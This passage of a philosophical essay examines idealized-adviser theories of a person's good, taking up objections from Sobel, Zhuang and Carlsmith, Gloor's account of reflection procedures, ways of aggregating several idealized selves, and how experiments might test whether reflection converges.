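5. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook is unlike living it.
6. Therefore no adviser can rank them all.

Suppose a young woman could live as a nun who never wants to leave her village. Her adviser, an idealized version of herself, comes to that life after forty years in cities and can't share the nun's contentment, because she knows what she has left behind. She can feel that contentment if she forgets the cities, but when her memory returns, she has to weigh it as someone who has lived in both places. Connie Rosati raised related doubts about whether an idealized self could compare such different experiences. Sobel adds that the adviser's outlook would keep changing, so her advice at one time might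 contradict her advice at another, and that the process might drive her mad.

*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard no ethical theory could meet. Anyone can invent a case that depends on an unsolvable problem, such as a bomb that goes off if a particular computer program ever stops running. The outline also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, whose adviser compares lives in pairs and ranks them accurately but not exactly, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. A reader of the outline observed that a day with a good book is plainly better than a day of being beaten up by baboons.

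Sobel could accept all this, because he is attacking a definition. If the adviser's verdict defines which life is better, then neither life is better when she can't reach one. Another reader accepted this result, since a good definition of "bald" also leaves some cases undecided. This response seems right. Sobel's argument shows that the ranking has gaps, possibly large ones, but other comparisons may still be clear. The father has spent hundreds of evenings in both places, so he can compare them without amnesia. The gaps matter more for a choice such as whether to have children.

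### An adviser who cares about other things

An adviser who could compare all the lives might no longer share the concerns of the person she advises. The argument needs three premises:

1. What is good for a person must be able to matter to her.
2. Full information could change her adviser so much that he cared about quite different things.
3. If he imagines himself in her place, he takes on her circumstances but still judges by his own concerns.

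If all three are true, she may have no reason to follow his advice. In an extreme case from Sobel, an adviser used to a perfect existence decides that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, and the best explanation it can give of the appeal is that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a field of happy puppies instead, but the giant warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He knows he would agree with the giant if he became it, but he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed.

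Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, uses a smaller case. David, miserable in a foreign country, is about to turn on the radio and doesn't know that there is a music festival nearby. Suppose his informed self would want him to go, because listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how anyone could know this, and finds fault with every answer:

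- If only the informed David can know it, the theory explains David's good by an unexplained desire of David's, which is circular.
- If others know it because David already loves music, his good depends on his present attitudes, and Railton wanted it to be independent of them.
- If others know it because David would come to love music once informed, that is no reason for the actual David, who may feel nothing for music now.

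The charge of circularity is the weakest of these. Facts about David's ears and brain could determine whether he would love the festival even if nobody could discover them. His present indifference is a better objection, but Railton has a partial answer, because the facts his account includes cover a person's ability to acquire new tastes. The advice is for David if an hour at the festival would make him love it, but for somebody else if he would first need ten years of training that changed most of what he cares about. There may be no exact line between these cases.

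### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith used to think it most likely that a thing is valuable for a person because she would value it after idealization. David Enoch had already questioned why a person's attitudes would need improving first if they create value. People replace a flat watch battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. One answer uses another of Sobel's examples, a person who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it. His indifference isn't yet an attitude to the taste. This is a reason to tell people what things are like, but not obviously a reason to make them cleverer, calmer or more consistent.

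Carlsmith's worry about circularity starts from the choice of procedure:

1. An idealized preference is right only because the right procedure produced it.
2. So nobody can choose the procedure by checking its results against an independent truth.
3. If the person's present attitudes choose it, those attitudes escape the scrutiny that all her others must pass, and they may also conflict.
4. If her idealized attitudes choose it, she needs a procedure for idealizing them first.

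He compares the last of these to telling a group to choose its voting method by using the best voting method. Requiring that a person approve of the procedure afterward doesn't help, since even Bob approved of becoming a conspiracy theorist. More checking doesn't help either. Ten copies of her could spend a thousand years checking each step of the argument, but a hundred copies could then check the ten.

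Even if everyone agrees that the person should have full information, what she would value remains indeterminate, partly because of path dependence. She also has to decide how much weight to give an elegant principle against a persistent intuition. Nick Beckstead suggested using whatever standards work in science, but Carlsmith doubts that they carry over. Simplicity may help physicists because the truth about nature is often simple, but if an idealized self sets the standard, there is no independent truth about value for simplicity to help find.

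New information can also leave a person with two consistent ways to respond. Someone who loves the heat of chillies may learn that a chemical is triggering her heat-sensing nerves and nothing in her mouth is hot. She might keep wanting the sensation or lose interest in it, and neither is a mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this change corruption before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Whether her idealized self should read it depends on which judgment is right.

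The problem of passivity arises when someone reaches the ideal conditions. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do under ideal conditions. She is already in them, and what she would do is try to do what she should. This reasoning is circular, and she can escape it only by making a choice without consulting a further idealized self. Carlsmith concedes that theories based on desire may avoid the circle, because desires simply arise. For example, Railton's adviser could find that he wants Lonnie to want water. The objection therefore applies mainly to theories based on what an ideal person would believe or choose.

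Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. They can still be wrong about how to achieve their ends, and they can consult imagined versions of themselves, but they have to decide how much authority those versions have. A friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him had produced it. Similarly, the father may find that there is no fact about what he wants on an ordinary Thursday. He can still decide to be a man who goes home on Thursdays, and that decision would give him a standard he could fail to meet.

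A choice guided by no standard looks arbitrary, as Gary Watson said of Frankfurt's "decisive commitment". Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, and says only that such choices differ from picking between two identical tins because people care about the result. One reader saw no need for a reply, since people's basic desires are arbitrary anyway and they have nothing else to start from. The word "create" also suggests more freedom than people have. The father can't stop feeling relieved just by deciding to, and Carlsmith accepts that some options aren't open to people.

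### Choosing how to reflect

Someone who wants to reflect has to make some of these choices before she starts. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the help available to her) and a strategy (how she uses it). One environment might be a quiet place with an AI assistant who answers only what she asks. Another might be a long list of yes-or-no questions written by a superintelligent adviser. The list could steer her away from known disasters, but she would have little control over the result. Gloor suggests that someone who reflects in comfortable surroundings may come to see herself as the guardian of a future utopia, whereas she would have wanted to help people in trouble if she had reflected among them.

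Strategies for reflection range from conservative, where a person protects the convictions she already has, to open-minded, where she learns as much as she can before forming any. Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for most people. Open-mindedness suits someone who doesn't yet know the options, but she has to stop at some point to reach a view, and she may have no sign of when. Learning more might not make the answers clear, and she might face one judgment call after another. If she puts off forming any convictions until the reflection procedure is over, she has already committed to trusting it more than her present views.

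Some people argue that open-mindedness has no downside. If all ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, people gain by reflecting, and if they lead to different conclusions, none is better than another. Gloor replies that for anyone who already has firm convictions, some of those conclusions are better than others. He compares moral views to athletic fitness, which could mean a marathon runner's body or a sprinter's. A marathon runner who learns that neither is the one true meaning of fitness has no reason to stop training. Similarly, if the father is sure about family dinners, he could lose something he cares about by submitting them to a procedure that might have led to any conclusion. But the same reasoning would let a fanatic refuse to read anything. Gloor partly answers this objection by treating possible blind spots as a reason to reflect more, though fanatics rarely suspect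 that they have blind spots.

### Living with several idealized selves

If there is no single idealized self, a person could consult several and trust what they share. Let S be a set of idealized selves, each with a consistent ranking. Then

X is better than Y for her if every member of S ranks X above Y

Suppose the father has three such selves, choosing between evenings at home, evenings at the office and alternating between them:

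| Idealized self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | home | alternate | office |
| Self 2 | alternate | home | office |
| Self 3 | alternate | office | home |

All three rank alternating above the office, so he has a reason to stop staying late every night. They disagree about whether home is better than the office or than alternating, so the rule leaves those comparisons open. The rule can never produce circular preferences, because each self is consistent. But a fourth self who liked the office best would remove their only agreement, so much depends on which selves are included. Carlsmith thinks the method still rules out a good deal. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now.

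A vote would settle more. Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament inspired a proposal in which many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, which avoids Sobel's problem with amnesia, but members must then judge lives that none of them has led, and somebody has to hand out the seats. Voting can also undo the consistency that idealization was supposed to supply. Suppose the three selves rank the options differently:

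- home, then office, then alternate
- office, then alternate, then home
- alternate, then home, then office

Two of the three selves prefer home to the office, two prefer the office to alternating, and two prefer alternating to home. Each self's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's.

Another reply is to idealize only in small steps that the person approves. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested starting with obvious improvements, such as removing urgent dangers, and letting each slightly better self choose the next step. The first steps are hard to fault, since most people would rather make decisions about their lives when rested. But the reader conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments, and that early steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

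Small steps can also add up. Suppose the father's preference for evenings at home is 7 out of 10, and each step lowers it by 0.1. He approves every step, but he changes along with the preference. After 50 steps it is 2, a result he might have refused at the start. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a limit on the total change, which would catch this. So would showing the original man the result and letting him refuse it. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that friends not claim to follow Fred's volition once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But a man who can veto everything he doesn't yet understand may miss changes he would have been grateful for. A reasonable compromise is to let him veto what others do on his behalf but not what he may go on to learn.

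People can also accept that their values are indeterminate. Railton allows that several sets of wants might appeal equally to A+, in which case A's good is plural. Gloor sees nothing wrong with what he calls under-defined values if the person understands her options, but he sees a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known her values could remain under-defined. For example, someone who avoids forming convictions because she expects the answer to appear eventually may want to change her approach when she learns that it might not.

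Disagreement among extrapolations is harder to accept when somebody has to act. Yudkowsky's machine would keep options open, but waiting closes some of them. The father's daughter will be seven for only one year, and if he waits for his extrapolations to agree on how to spend it, he will have spent it one way or another before he has an answer.

### What an experiment could settle

Much of this dispute depends on whether different routes of reflection converge, which is partly an empirical question. Railton recognized this in 1986. He thought people could often predict how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that many small changes might lead all the way to A+. But this would work only if the order of the changes didn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'". He also noticed that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which suggests that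 complete information might fully determine a person's desires. But a shared upbringing could produce both the beliefs and the desires. A better test would be to give the same information to people chosen at random and see whether their desires grew more alike.

Several other premises can be tested by experiment. Researchers could test whether vivid descriptions of a life let people predict how they would judge it after living it, at least for lives they can try for a year. They could also test Railton's claim that people lose confidence in a desire when they become convinced that their informed selves would not support it. That seems likely for Lonnie's desire for milk and much less likely when the informed self is the galaxy-sized brain. Brandt's procedure is the easiest to try, since it needs only facts, repetition and time.

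Short experiments are better at refuting convergence than at confirming it. If two groups hear the same arguments in opposite orders and still differ after months of reflecting on all of them, order has mattered for that question, at least for that amount of reflection. The order effects among professional philosophers are a warning. A shrinking gap is harder to interpret. Suppose it falls from 16 points to 10 and then to about 7 over three sessions. Two formulas fit these figures almost equally well, where n is the number of sessions after the first:

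gap = 4 + 12 / 2ⁿ

gap = 16 / (1 + 0.6n)

After three sessions, the gap is 7.0 points in the first case and 7.3 in the second, a difference that few experiments could detect. After a hundred more, the gap is still 4 points in the first case but almost zero in the second. Matching averages would not prove convergence either, since opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

Even if every route of reflection led to the same values, that alone would not give those values authority. All the routes might pass through the same seductive but empty idea, or through an experience as gripping as an addictive drug. Carlsmith would let a person reject even an endpoint that every route reached. That seems reasonable when she cannot understand why the routes converge, but too permissive when they converge because each involves correcting the same false belief. Experimenters would therefore need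 to record what changed people's minds as well as the values they ended up with.

An AI could simulate lines of reflection that nobody has time to complete, but researchers could check its predictions only against short ones. Small errors could accumulate over the longer ones. If the AI predicted each step of a person's reflection correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all of 100 steps right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Some errors might cancel out or leave the person's conclusion unchanged, depending on how sensitive the reflection is to small changes along the way.
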